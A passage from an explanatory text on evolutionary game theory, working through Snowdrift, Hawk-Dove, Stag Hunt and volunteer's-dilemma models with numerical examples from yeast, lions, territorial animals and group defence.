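|---|---|---|
| **Digs** | 3 | 2 |
| **Stays in the car** | 4 | 0 |

At the stable mix, two thirds of drivers dig. A driver who stays in the car earns 4 if the other driver digs and nothing otherwise, which averages about 2.67. A driver who digs earns 3 if the other driver also digs and 2 otherwise, which also averages about 2.67. If everyone dug, everyone would earn 3. The matching Hawk-Dove contest has V = 2 and C = 6, with each payoff 2 lower than in the table. Its stable share of hawks is V/C, or one third, the same as the share of drivers who stay in the car.

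The loss comes from the one meeting in nine in which both drivers stay in their cars and earn nothing. When one driver digs for both, the pair earns 4 + 2 = 6, the same as two diggers earn together. Averaged over all meetings, each driver loses a third of a unit.

Cooperation persists here even though a third of the drivers are idle. The road opens in eight meetings out of nine, and the idle drivers earn no more than the diggers. If only diggers remained, some would do better by stopping, and the idle share would return to a third. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the idle share would keep growing from a third until nobody dug. An observer cannot distinguish these cases by counting free-riders once, and needs to see whether cooperators do better than defectors when cooperators are rare.

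Maynard Smith and Parker point out that a mixed ESS can take two forms. A third of the drivers might never dig, or every driver might stay in the car a third of the time. The averages are the same, so a count of how many dig does not show that there are two kinds of individual. Neither the presence nor the absence of drivers who never dig is evidence against a Snowdrift game.

A stable mix can leave everyone worse off than full cooperation would. If the labour costs 3 instead of 2, three fifths of drivers stay in their cars and the road remains blocked in 36% of meetings. Drivers then average 1.6 each, while full cooperation would pay them 2.5. One of EvoLudo's simulations starts with very few defectors and settles at about the same mix, roughly 60% defectors and 40% cooperators.

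### Where the Snowdrift game ends

As the cost of digging approaches b, the stable share of diggers falls towards zero. Once c exceeds b, a driver does better by staying put than by digging alone, so P exceeds S. Two diggers still gain as long as c is below 2b. Doebeli and Hauert note that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when c is between b and 2b. For example, with b = 4 and c = 5, T is 4, R is 1.5, P is 0 and S is −1. If c is above 2b, there is no dilemma because clearing the road isn't worthwhile even for two drivers.

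The other border depends on what a second digger contributes. So far, a second digger has only shared the labour. Now suppose that digging together also opens the road early enough to give each driver an extra benefit d. Each driver's payoff from mutual cooperation is then b + d − c/2, while a free-rider's is still b. With b = 4 and c = 2, a d of 0.5 reduces the stable share of free-riders from a third to a fifth. When d is 1, free-riding on a partner who digs no longer has any advantage, and when d is above 1, digging is the better choice whatever the partner does. In general, the game becomes by-product mutualism when d exceeds c/2, as long as b is greater than c.

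If d exceeds c/2 but a lone digger would lose by digging, the game is a Stag Hunt. Iyer and Killingback describe a case of this kind with two people in a rowing boat. Suppose reaching the destination is worth 1 to each, arriving in time for a party is worth another 3, they arrive in time only if both row, and rowing costs each rower c. If c is below 1, rowing is always the better choice. If c is between 1 and 3, the game is a Stag Hunt, and if it is between 3 and 4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. No value of c produces a Snowdrift game, because the second rower adds more than the first. In a Snowdrift game, the first contribution must benefit the person who makes it by more than it costs them, and the second by less.

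The lone digger's help is a by-product in Connor's sense. The driver digs because getting home is worth more than the labour, and would dig even if nobody else were there. Letting another driver through takes no extra work. The temptation to free-ride does not change this, because it concerns what the driver would do if the other one were digging. Joining a partner already at work, however, only shifts half the labour, c/2, from the partner to the newcomer. The Snowdrift game therefore contains a by-product benefit but is not by-product mutualism, which requires that the newcomer also gain by joining an active partner.

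Hauert and colleagues compare the border between the Snowdrift game and the Prisoner's Dilemma to an older distinction between weak and strong altruism. A weak altruist does worse than its partner but better than if it had not helped. A strong altruist would have been better off not helping.

#### Yeast on both sides of the borders

Baker's yeast growing on sucrose makes invertase, an enzyme that splits the sugar into glucose and fructose outside the cell. Most of the glucose and fructose drifts away to other cells. Some strains lack a working copy of the invertase gene, so they use no resources making the enzyme and live on the sugars that producers release.

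*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* (2025) recounts that producers and non-producers of invertase coexisted in laboratory experiments. Biologists had regarded the enzyme as a costly public good, because about 99% of the glucose escapes, and had expected non-producers to take over. An important reason for the coexistence was that producers keep the remaining 1%, which lets them grow considerably faster than non-producers when producers are rare and sucrose is the only food. In the game, this means that S exceeds P. The article uses the case to warn that calling a trait cooperative can lead researchers to expect the wrong outcome.

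*Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* describes how the outcome in the same system depends on how much fitness a producer loses by making invertase and what fraction of the sugar it captures. Producers can die out, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma; coexist with non-producers, as in the Snowdrift game; or take over, as in by-product mutualism.

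Real yeast also differs from the drivers' game. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues found in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (2010) that a population can do best when only some of its cells make the enzyme. That cannot happen with the snowdrift payoffs, where the average is highest if everyone digs. In a game between pairs, it requires a cooperator and a defector to earn more in total than two cooperators (T + S > 2R).

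It is also unclear how often yeast plays any of these games in the wild. Meadows (2010), in *The Upside of Slackers*, a summary of MacLean and colleagues' study, wrote that about a tenth of strains do not secrete invertase. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, found that all 110 strains they examined from natural habitats produced it. They suggested that differences between strains might reflect how much sucrose is available in different places. The laboratory work is good evidence that changing the costs and the private share can change the game, but not that free-riding strains persist in nature.

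#### Working harder or less hard

In a graded version of the game that Hauert describes, each driver chooses an effort u between 0 and 1 instead of either digging or sitting still. Each driver's benefit depends on the pair's total effort, while the cost depends only on their own effort.

In one of Hauert's examples, a total effort of x brings each player 7x − 1.5x², and an effort of u costs the individual 4.6u − u². Selection then takes the whole population to an effort of 0.6, where it stays, so everybody contributes a moderate amount. If the cost is 8u − u² instead, effort falls to zero. If it is 2u − u², effort rises to the maximum, because a little more effort always benefits the individual more than it costs. Hauert describes this last case as cooperation evolving merely as a by-product.

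With slightly different curves, the population again approaches 0.6 but then splits into high and low contributors, which recreates the original mix of cooperators and defectors. An intermediate contribution is best if benefits level off faster than costs, but if costs level off faster, the population divides because players that do either more or less than the rest have an advantage. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, also found that populations which begin with separate cooperators and cheaters often merge into one type. The prediction of a classic mix therefore applies more to all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to join a hunt, than to how hard an animal works once it has joined.

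### When one works and the other does not

The mix is also stable only if the players cannot tell their roles apart. Maynard Smith and Parker stress that a strategy is an ESS only relative to the alternatives considered, and the mix is no longer an ESS if those alternatives include choosing by role.

Suppose one driver is always uphill of the drift and the other downhill, each driver is equally often in either position, and digging costs the same in both. A few drivers adopt the rule "dig if uphill, stay in the car if downhill". With b = 4 and c = 2, they earn 2.67 against the rest of the population, as everyone else does. When two of them meet, exactly one digs, and they average 3. A driver who ignores position averages only 2.33 against a rule-follower, so the rule spreads. Once it is common, nobody gains by breaking it, because an uphill driver who refuses to dig gets 0 instead of 2, and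 a downhill driver who helps gets 3 instead of 4.

The opposite rule, under which the downhill driver digs, is just as stable. Maynard Smith and Parker found the same pair of outcomes in contests between owners and intruders. Under the rule game theorists call Bourgeois, owners fight and intruders retreat. Under anti-Bourgeois, the roles are reversed.

A signal that both players can see works like a role. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property* applies the Chicken game to shared tasks such as maintaining irrigation systems and guarding pastures. In its example, the player who does the work gets 6 and the other gets 10. These are the payoffs of the drivers' game doubled and increased by 2. If the players agree to let a chance event decide who works, each gets 8 on average. Without this signal they average 7.33, because in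 a ninth of cases nobody does the job.

An agreement that one of the drivers digs needs no enforcement, because neither would want to break it. Their problem is settling who digs, since each would prefer that the agreement named the other. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, Sugden (2005) writes in *Free Riders* that the only problem is enforcing an agreement that both people would like to make.

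#### Owners and intruders

In many species, individuals seem to leave a territory to whichever arrived first, which looks like the Bourgeois rule. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* reports that the reverse is almost unknown in nature. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* cite Maynard Smith's example of a social spider in which owners give way to intruders. The basic game doesn't explain this imbalance, because the two rules are equally stable in it, so owners and intruders must usually differ in some way that matters to the fight.

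The best-known test of a pure convention supports the same conclusion. Male speckled wood butterflies wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. In an early experiment, a researcher netted the owner of a patch, waited for another male to arrive, and then released the first. The new owner always won the brief contest, as the convention predicts. But when owners left on their own and returned to find another male there, they usually retook the patch. A later cage experiment showed that males persist longer if they have recently met females near the territory. Leimar and McNamara review these studies and conclude that owners tend to win mainly because they are better fighters or because the territory is worth more to them.

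#### Strong and weak partners

Differences in ability can settle who works even more firmly than a convention. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, consider drivers who find digging unequally hard, perhaps because the drift lies on a slope. In one of their cases, getting home adds 5 to any driver's payoff, but clearing the road alone subtracts about 2.6 at some locations and 5.4 at others. Drivers at the easier locations gain by digging alone and so have the payoffs of a Snowdrift game, while drivers at the harder ones would lose by digging alone and have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If one of each meets, the driver at the harder location never does better by digging, so the only stable outcome is that the other does all the work.

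If both costs are below b, either driver could end up as the one who digs. Maynard Smith and Parker studied a similar case, a contest of endurance between animals with unequal amounts to gain. They called the outcome "common-sense" if the animal with more to gain persists and "paradoxical" if the other does, and showed that a population which at first ignored the difference would evolve towards the common-sense outcome. The same argument applies to the drivers. When the mix of digging and waiting gives both the same average payoff, digging is slightly better than waiting for a driver who finds it easy and slightly worse for one who finds it hard. The rule "dig if it is easy for you" can therefore spread when it is rare, but the opposite rule cannot.

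*Evolutionary Stability in the Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma* presents a comparable model with one strong player and several weak ones, based on the single dominant breeder in some groups of bees, ants and monkeys. This model also has stable outcomes in which exactly one member volunteers and the rest free-ride.

#### Partners of different species

When the partners belong to two species, each individual's role is fixed at birth. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) note in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that the mix then becomes unstable. With b = 4 and c = 2, members of each species do best to work if fewer than two thirds of the other species work, and to stop if more do. If slightly more than two thirds of species A work, members of species B do better by working less, which makes working even more worthwhile for A. Eventually every member of one species works and every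 member of the other free-rides.

Which species ends up working can depend on how fast each evolves. If both begin with fewer than two thirds of their members working, both evolve towards working more, but the faster one passes the threshold first, and the slower one then does better by stopping. If both begin above two thirds, they evolve towards working less, and the faster one ends up not working. There are more possible starting points below two thirds than above it, so if all are equally likely, the slower species has the advantage, which biologists call the Red King effect. If the threshold is below one half, which happens when c is more than two thirds of b, the faster species has the advantage instead.

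Each member of the working species earns 2 and would earn nothing if it stopped working, and its partner's free riding adds nothing to its costs. The idle species is therefore not a parasite, though an observer who saw only the final state might mistake it for one.

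## Checking how hardship and prey size change the game

The payoffs in a hunt or a defence depend on conditions, so the same two animals can face different games in mild and harsh seasons. In 1992, Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin proposed the common-enemy hypothesis, which holds that unrelated animals cooperate for immediate, selfish reasons when they face the "common enemy of a sufficiently adverse environment", such as a predator or a hard winter.

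The idea is much older than the game theory. *A two-player iterated survival game* (Wakeley and Nowak, 2019) traces it to Peter Kropotkin, who in 1902 described animals in northern Eurasia surviving winters and migrations by supporting one another. Kropotkin did not work out how adversity would favour helping, or consider that a helper might lose by helping.

Andras, Lazarus and Roberts (2007), in *Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation*, mention alpine plants, worms, fish, mole-rats and monkeys that cooperate more where life is harsher or less predictable. But these examples do not show that harshness works by changing the payoffs of a single encounter. Andras and colleagues offer another explanation, that animals in harsh places experience their resources as more uncertain and that this uncertainty favours cooperation.

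### What the first and second hunters add

The earlier lion examples show that hardship can either help or hinder cooperation. In these examples, two lionesses hunting together succeeded 80% of the time. Lowering a lone hunter's success from 60% to 40% turned a Snowdrift game into by-product mutualism, because a lioness no longer gained by staying behind while the other hunted. Lowering it to 10% produced a Stag Hunt, because hunting without help was no longer worthwhile.

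De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments*, found the same ambiguity in a more general model. They confirmed the boomerang effect, in which a defector suffers from its own defection, and found that hardship strengthens it. This effect raises R relative to T. But they also identified a "sucker effect", in which an animal in a harsh environment gains little by cooperating when its partner does not, and this lowers S relative to P.

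In one version of their model, hardship makes the partners' efforts more complementary, meaning that each effort is worth more when combined with the other. Suppose that a joint hunt brings each partner V, that a hunt by only one of them brings each partner (1 − k)V, and that hunting costs the hunter c. Then

R − T = kV − c and S − P = (1 − k)V − c.

If k is one half, the first and second hunters add the same amount. As k rises towards 1, the second hunter adds more and the first adds less. The effect of hardship therefore depends on whether c is more or less than half of V.

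Let V be 10, and let hardship raise k from 0.5 for the easier prey to 0.8 for the harder prey. If hunting costs 6, the easier prey produces a Prisoner's Dilemma, since a hunter adds only 5 to its own meal whatever its partner does. With the harder prey, the first hunter adds 2 and the second adds 8, so the game is a Stag Hunt and joint hunting becomes possible. If hunting costs 2.5, everyone hunts the easier prey, which is by-product mutualism. The harder prey again produces a Stag Hunt, but here hardship makes it possible for cooperation to collapse.

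These two Stag Hunts differ in how common hunting must already be to persist. When the cost of hunting is 6, it spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already hunts. When the cost is 2.5, it dies out only if fewer than one in twelve do. Hardship can therefore sustain high-cost cooperation once it is common, but cannot get it started. When the cost is low, hardship makes cooperation vulnerable only to a disturbance severe enough to push the share of hunters below one in twelve.

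The threshold might be easier to cross if hungry animals take more risks. Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page (2021), in *Dying to cooperate*, found that people playing a hunting game favoured the high-risk, high-reward option when conditions were harsher and starvation was close. This changes how the players choose but not what the second hunter adds.

All of this assumes that two hunters do as well in hard times as in easy ones. If hardship also reduces what a pair can catch, hunting may not be worth the effort, as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma hunt.

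Prey size can also affect how likely a hunter is to make the difference between success and failure. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, considers groups that get nothing unless enough members take part. Suppose a kill is worth 10 to each member of a group of three, and each hunter loses 6 by hunting. If the prey requires two hunters, a member makes the difference only when exactly one of the other two hunts. In a randomly formed group, this happens at most half the time, so a member always does better on average by not hunting. If larger prey requires all three, a member makes the difference whenever both others hunt. A member then does better on average by hunting if more than about 77% of the population hunts. Cooperation can therefore be stable when the prey is large, even if it would be impossible with smaller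 prey.

The effect of hardship also depends on who gets to eat. In *Harsh environments* (De Jaegher, 2019), hardship consistently discourages cooperation if defectors receive no share of the benefit. An animal that stays behind then gets nothing in any season, so hardship does not strengthen the reason to join an active partner, but it still weakens the reason to hunt alone. In the opposite case, where contributors receive no share, hardship consistently encourages cooperation, which is the common-enemy effect. This is one of the easier predictions to test because an observer can often see which animals eat.

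### More attacks

De Jaegher and Hoyer's other version concerns defence, and hardship is the number of attacks. For example, two animals might share a territory worth 10 to each of them, and each can guard one side. Each attack strikes a side at random, and the pair loses that side if it is unguarded. If they lose both sides, the territory is worth nothing. Whether each animal should guard depends on how much the territory is worth when only one side remains.

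| Value to each animal of one remaining side | Gain from guarding with one attack | Gain from guarding with three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 whatever the partner does | 4.4 whatever the partner does |
| 2 | 4 whatever the partner does | 7 if the partner guards, 2.5 if it does not |

An animal that leaves its side unguarded has a one in two chance of keeping it after one attack, but only a one in eight chance after three. If each surviving side adds 5 to the animal's payoff and guarding subtracts 3, the extra attacks turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into by-product mutualism, as the common-enemy hypothesis predicts. Because the two sides are independent here, an animal gains as much from guarding its own side whether or not its partner guards the other.

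If one remaining side is worth only 2, an animal gains much less from guarding it alone. More attacks then turn by-product mutualism into a Stag Hunt when guarding costs 3, and a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt when guarding costs 5. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) found the same pattern. More attacks encouraged cooperation when the defenders' efforts were weakly complementary, but when those efforts were strongly complementary, more attacks encouraged cooperation only at high costs.

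De Jaegher then let the attacker evolve as well, so that the number of attacks depended on the defence. The common-enemy effect survived only at the lowest levels of complementarity, while at high levels adversity still discouraged cooperation that required little sacrifice. This is a substantial limitation for a hypothesis about predators, because predators, unlike cold weather, can adjust their behaviour.

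An enemy that chooses its target may also change which game the defenders are playing. De Jaegher and Hoyer's working paper *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* compared a natural threat, against which the defenders' efforts add up, with a common enemy, against which the smallest effort determines how well everyone is protected. The natural threat produced a Prisoner's Dilemma and the common enemy produced a Stag Hunt. The smallest-effort assumption suits an attacker that can find the weakest point in a defence, but not one that strikes at random.

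Cooperation has better prospects when animals depend on their partners for survival. Wakeley and Nowak studied pairs that face the same danger repeatedly, where an animal whose partner dies must face the rest alone. For example, suppose a pair must survive several cold nights. With a helper as its partner, a selfish animal survives each night with probability 0.95 and a helper with probability 0.90. With a selfish partner, those probabilities fall to 0.82 and 0.80. An animal alone survives each night with probability 0.5, and partners live or die independently.

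Over one night, this game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Over four nights, an animal paired with a helper survives with probability 0.537 if it helps and 0.532 if it is selfish. The selfish animal is safer on any given night when both are alive, but it is more likely to end up alone. With a selfish partner, the probabilities are 0.375 for a helper and 0.326 for a selfish animal. Helping therefore improves an animal's chance of surviving four nights with either kind of partner, so the four-night game is by-product mutualism.

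Wakeley and Nowak proved that repeating any game enough times will favour cooperation if two cooperators are more likely to both survive a round than any other pair is, and more likely to both survive than a lone animal is to survive. But if an animal does worse with a companion than alone, repetition can make cooperation less likely. A biologist therefore cannot tell whether a longer winter should make animals more or less cooperative without knowing how lone animals fare.

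### Strong and weak partners

So far, the partners have been equal, but large differences between them can reverse the effect of hardship. In the earlier hunt, two partners together obtain food worth 20, while a lone hunter obtains 10 from easy prey and 4 from hard prey. Equal partners get 10 each from a joint hunt. If a strong partner takes 80% of any food, the weak one gets 4 from a joint hunt.

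| | Hunting costs 6 | Hunting costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal partners, easy prey** | Neither hunts | Both hunt |
| **Equal partners, hard prey** | Both or neither | Both or neither |
| **Unequal partners, easy prey** | Strong partner hunts alone | Strong partner hunts alone |
| **Unequal partners, hard prey** | Neither hunts | Both hunt |

With easy prey, the strong partner gains 8 by hunting alone, so it hunts whether the cost is 2.5 or 6. The weak partner would add only 2 to its own meal by joining, so it doesn't hunt. Hard prey reduces the strong partner's gain from hunting alone to 3.2. If hunting costs 6, the strong partner stops hunting, and the weak partner has no reason to hunt in its place. But hard prey also raises the weak partner's gain from joining to 3.2, so if hunting costs 2.5, both animals hunt.

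Between equal partners, hardship makes high-effort cooperation possible and low-effort cooperation fragile. When partners are very unequal, these effects reverse, so high-effort cooperation ends and low-effort cooperation grows stronger. This happens because different animals are close to changing their behavior. With unequal partners, the outcome depends on whether the strong one would still work alone and whether the weak one would join it.

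Moderate hardship would bring the weak partner into the hunt, but severe hardship could stop both partners from hunting. If a lone hunter obtained only a tenth as much as a pair, the strong partner would get 1.6 from hunting alone, less than the cost of 2.5. It would then hunt only if the weak partner did too, so again either both would hunt or neither would.

This would be difficult to test in the field because the predictions depend on costs relative to benefits, and biologists can rarely measure either in units of fitness. Larger prey may also be more dangerous. If hunting a buffalo makes a second lion more useful but also raises the cost of joining, comparing buffalo hunts with zebra hunts would mix two effects that can act in opposite directions.

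### Larger prey and leftovers

Larger prey can favour cooperation because the killer may not be able to eat it all, even if larger prey is no harder to catch. The model by Király and colleagues, introduced earlier, isolates this effect because the chance of a kill depends on whether each predator stalks or chases, but not on the size of the prey.

In the example, a predator of size m kills prey of mass m³ and can eat up to m. Stalking reduces a predator's payoff by 0.1m, and chasing reduces it by 0.2m. Two stalkers each succeed 10% of the time. When one predator stalks and the other chases, the stalker succeeds 42.5% of the time and the chaser 20%, because the chase throws the herd into disarray, which helps the stalker. Two chasers each succeed 40% of the time. Successes are independent, so both predators may make a kill. A successful predator doesn't guard what it cannot eat, so a partner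 whose attack failed can feed on the remains.

Chasing is the cooperative choice here. A predator's payoff is the food from its own kills, plus any leftovers it eats after failing, minus the cost of the attack. When m is 1.2, a kill weighs 1.728. The killer eats 1.2 and leaves 0.528. A chaser paired with a stalker therefore earns

0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.425 × 0.528 − 0.24 = 0.180.

The same calculation gives the other payoffs, and repeating it at a smaller and a larger size shows how the game changes.

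| Body size m | Both chase (R) | Chaser with a stalker (S) | Stalker with a chaser (T) | Both stalk (P) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | −0.058 | 0.138 | −0.029 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.367 | 0.180 | 0.451 | 0.048 | Hawk-Dove |
| 1.5 | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.660 | 0.135 | Harmony game, with R and T tied |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when m is between about 0.58 and 1, Hawk-Dove between 1 and about 1.41, and a harmony game above that. When m is 1.2, the stable probability of stalking is about 0.39. Each predator's average payoff is then 0.294, less than the 0.367 it would get if all of them chased.

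When prey size (m) is below 1, a predator can eat everything it kills, so there are no leftovers. Above that size, leftovers help a chaser more than a stalker. At m = 1.2, they add 0.180 to the payoff of a chaser paired with a stalker, because the stalker is fairly likely to kill something. They add only 0.048 to the payoff of a stalker paired with another stalker, because the other stalker is very unlikely to make a kill. Without leftovers, these two payoffs would both be zero and stalking would still be the better choice against a chaser, so everyone would stalk.

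Leftovers also reduce the advantage of stalking while the partner chases. At m = 1.2, they reduce it from 0.15 to 0.084. The advantage disappears at m of about 1.41, the square root of 2, where a single kill fully feeds two predators. The leftovers are a by-product in the sense used earlier, since the killer has already eaten as much as it can.

Body size also evolves in this model. Király and colleagues assume that mutations change behaviour more often than size and that selection acts quickly, so behaviour reaches its stable state before size changes again. A population that starts above about 0.58 grows larger and passes through any remaining games in the table. One that starts below that size shrinks. At those sizes, two stalkers do better than two chasers, so there is no dilemma even though no predator chases. Smaller predators also lose less from their attacks, which mostly fail.

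The sequence depends on the chosen numbers. Leftovers appear as predators get larger only if prey mass grows faster than appetite. In their *Supplementary Information to Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma*, Király, Varga and Garay show that other success rates can produce any of the four basic games, including a Stag Hunt, even with the same kind of prey, appetite and cost functions. They call theirs a toy model rather than a description of lions, partly because female lions that hunt together are related, whereas the model's predators are asexual and meet at random.

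To use the idea, a biologist would need to know whether a carcass contains more than its killer can eat, and whether a partner that failed to catch prey can get at the remains. If the killer guards the remains or returns to them later, they don't make chasing safer. In this model cooperation increases as food becomes more plentiful, so a large carcass is not evidence of a common enemy.

### Yeast partners with more or less food

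Tim Hoek, Kevin Axelrod and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature*, tested how food supply changes the relationship between two genetically modified strains of yeast. Each strain leaked an amino acid that the other needed but could not make. One produced extra leucine, and the other produced extra tryptophan.

Every day, the researchers diluted the cultures tenfold with fresh medium, so a strain had to multiply tenfold each day to maintain its numbers. They varied the supply of both amino acids and compared each strain's final numbers with and without its partner. With no amino acids in the medium, both strains died out even when grown together. With a little, each died out alone but they survived together. With more, each could survive alone but grew better with its partner.

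Beyond that, one strain benefited at the other's expense, then both did worse together than apart, and at the highest concentrations the faster-growing strain displaced the other. The strains still shared amino acids, but this now mattered less than their competition for everything else. *Modeling microbial cross-feeding at intermediate scale portrays community dynamics and species coexistence* describes similar changes in a model of strains exchanging leucine and lysine, although there both strains kept benefiting over a broad range of supplies.

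This is good evidence that scarcity can make partners more valuable to each other. The experiment also revealed a danger that the common-enemy hypothesis leaves out. When food was scarce enough for the strains to depend on each other, cultures died out if they began with too few cells or too uneven a mixture, while larger and more balanced ones survived. A Stag Hunt has a similar threshold, but in this experiment survival depended on the number of cells as well as the proportion of each type.

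Hoek and colleagues also found a way to detect the danger of collapse without growing the two strains separately. Near collapse, the ratio of the strains settled quickly while the total population recovered slowly. In rich conditions, the total settled before the ratio did.

The strains were nearly identical genetically, so they competed unusually strongly. Partners with more distinct needs might remain mutualists in richer conditions. More importantly, neither strain could stop helping. The experiment measured how hardship changed the effect of two existing producers on each other's numbers. It did not test whether producing would have evolved or how hardship affects the temptation to defect.

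In a simulation, Hoek and colleagues added a strain that made both amino acids and another that made neither. The strain that made neither took over when food was abundant, as one would expect if hardship sustains cooperation. But when food was very scarce, the strain that made both won, and it did not need a partner.

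## Extending the games to larger groups and to neighbours

The two-player results do not apply directly to larger groups, where an animal can free-ride on several others instead of a single partner. A meerkat in a group of ten, for example, has nine others that might stand guard in its place. The two-player results also assume that individuals meet at random, although many animals interact mostly with their neighbours.

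### One volunteer is enough

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied groups in which a single member can provide a benefit for everyone. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) retells Diekmann's example, in which several prisoners each face ten years in jail unless at least one of them confesses. Anyone who confesses serves one year, and the rest go free.

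More generally, each of N members gets b if at least one of them acts, and each volunteer bears the full cost c, which is less than b. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. A second volunteer neither adds to the benefit nor reduces the first one's cost, so with two players R equals S, but the payoffs otherwise follow the Snowdrift order.

A volunteer earns b − c for certain. A member who holds back earns b unless all the other N − 1 members hold back too. If each of them does so with probability q, holding back earns b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The two options are equally good when

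q^(N−1) = c/b.

The mix is stable because volunteering is the better choice when members hold back more often than this and the worse choice when they hold back less often.

Adding potential helpers makes it more likely that nobody helps. If the cost of acting is half the benefit to each member (c/b = 0.5), each player in a pair holds back half the time, and nobody acts in 25% of cases. In a group of five, each member holds back 84% of the time, and nobody acts in 42% of cases. In a group of ten, these figures rise to 93% and 46%.

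This happens because a member is indifferent between acting and waiting only if there is a 50% chance that all the others will hold back, whatever the size of the group. The group fails if that member also holds back, and each member's chance of holding back rises towards 1 as the group grows. The failure rate therefore rises towards 50% but never exceeds it.

Everyone earns b − c on average, whatever the size of the group. Diekmann noted that members could guarantee themselves this much by always volunteering. An individual doing the job alone would earn the same. The losses when nobody acts exactly cancel out the gains from sometimes free-riding.

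Diekmann connected the game to research by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané on bystanders, who may fail to help in an emergency because responsibility is spread among them. The payoffs alone produce a similar pattern in the model, with each person less likely to volunteer in a larger group. Goeree, Holt and Smith, in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found that people in a laboratory version also volunteered less in larger groups.

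A group can avoid this waste if its members know whose turn it is. Any arrangement with exactly one volunteer is stable, but Diekmann (1993) noted that groups can rarely reach such an arrangement without coordination. Archetti gives the example of Florida scrub jays, which take turns on watch with little overlap. If N animals take equal turns, each earns b − c/N on average, which does increase with group size.

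#### Alarm calls among relatives

Archetti applied the volunteer's dilemma to alarm calls. In this case, b is the harm that a warning prevents and c is the cost of calling, such as a greater risk of attack. An animal that warns relatives also gains indirectly from their survival. If the average relatedness in the group is r, the stable mix satisfies

q^(N−1) = c / (b[1 + r(N − 1)]).

When c/b is 0.5, the chance that no animal in a group of ten calls is 46% if the animals are unrelated and 7% if they are full siblings.

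This assumes that every member loses the full amount b if no one calls. If the predator takes only one victim, each member's expected loss shrinks as the group grows, and so does its reason to call. Archetti found that, in this case, relatives are usually most likely to be warned in a group of intermediate size. Such a group is unlikely to stay at that size unless its members keep outsiders away, because outsiders still gain by joining.

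### Sharing the work

When more people volunteer, each often has less work to do. *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games* (Souza, Pacheco and Santos, 2009) describes a snowdrift blocking a crossroads where N drivers meet. If clearing it takes a total effort c and k drivers dig, each digger contributes c/k, and all N drivers get home.

A driver's digging makes the difference only if nobody else digs, which happens with probability q^(N−1). The expected cost of digging depends on how many others join in. Somebody digs with probability 1 − q^N, and the labour then costs c in total. Since N(1 − q) drivers dig on average, the expected cost to each digger is c(1 − q^N)/[N(1 − q)]. At the stable mix, this equals the expected gain:

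b q^(N−1) = c(1 − q^N) / [N(1 − q)].

With two drivers, this gives the earlier result, q = c/(2b − c). For larger groups, the equation generally has to be solved numerically. The table compares the two games when c/b is 0.5.

| Group size | Chance that a member acts, full cost each | Chance that nobody acts, full cost each | Chance that a member acts, shared cost | Chance that nobody acts, shared cost |
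|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 26% | 22% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 13% | 25% |

Sharing the cost roughly halves the failure rate, but larger groups still fail more often than smaller ones. Their average payoff is nevertheless slightly higher, rising from 0.67b in a pair to 0.71b in a group of ten, because those who dig have more help. If everyone dug, the average payoff would rise from 0.75b to 0.95b, so larger groups fall further short of what they could get.

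### When extra helpers add less

In both games, the first contributor provides the whole benefit, but in many real groups later contributors add something too. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation*, list group foraging, territorial defence and defence against predators as Snowdrift games with many players. Whether these are Snowdrift games depends on how much each additional animal contributes.

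Doebeli and Hauert describe a model that makes this explicit. The first contributor adds v to every member's payoff, including its own. The second adds wv, the third adds w²v, and so on, while each pays c. If w is below 1, each contributor adds less than the one before. Cooperators and defectors coexist if the first contributor gains by contributing (v > c) but the last one in a full group does not (w^(N−1)v < c). The stable share of cooperators is then

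x\* = [1 − (c/v)^(1/(N−1))] / (1 − w).

For example, let five animals form a group, with v at 2 and c at 1.

| w | Added to each member's payoff by successive contributors | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 2, 1.6, 1.28, 1.02, 0.82 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 2, 1.8, 1.62, 1.46, 1.31 | 100% |

The top row is the volunteer's dilemma. In the bottom row, even the fifth contributor has a net gain from contributing, so the game is by-product mutualism. If neither the first nor the last contributor gains, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If w is above 1, each contributor adds more than the one before, so the first may lose by contributing while the last gains, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. The two comparisons used to classify two-player games therefore also work for groups, as long as the value added by each successive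 contribution either keeps falling or keeps rising.

The effect of group size depends on whether members divide the benefit. A warning is worth as much to each of ten meerkats as to each of five, but ten lions get smaller shares of a zebra than five do. If members divide a fixed amount equally, v shrinks as the group grows. Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, points out that reducing the size of such a group can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Snowdrift game, and eventually into by-product mutualism.

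### When one contributor is not enough

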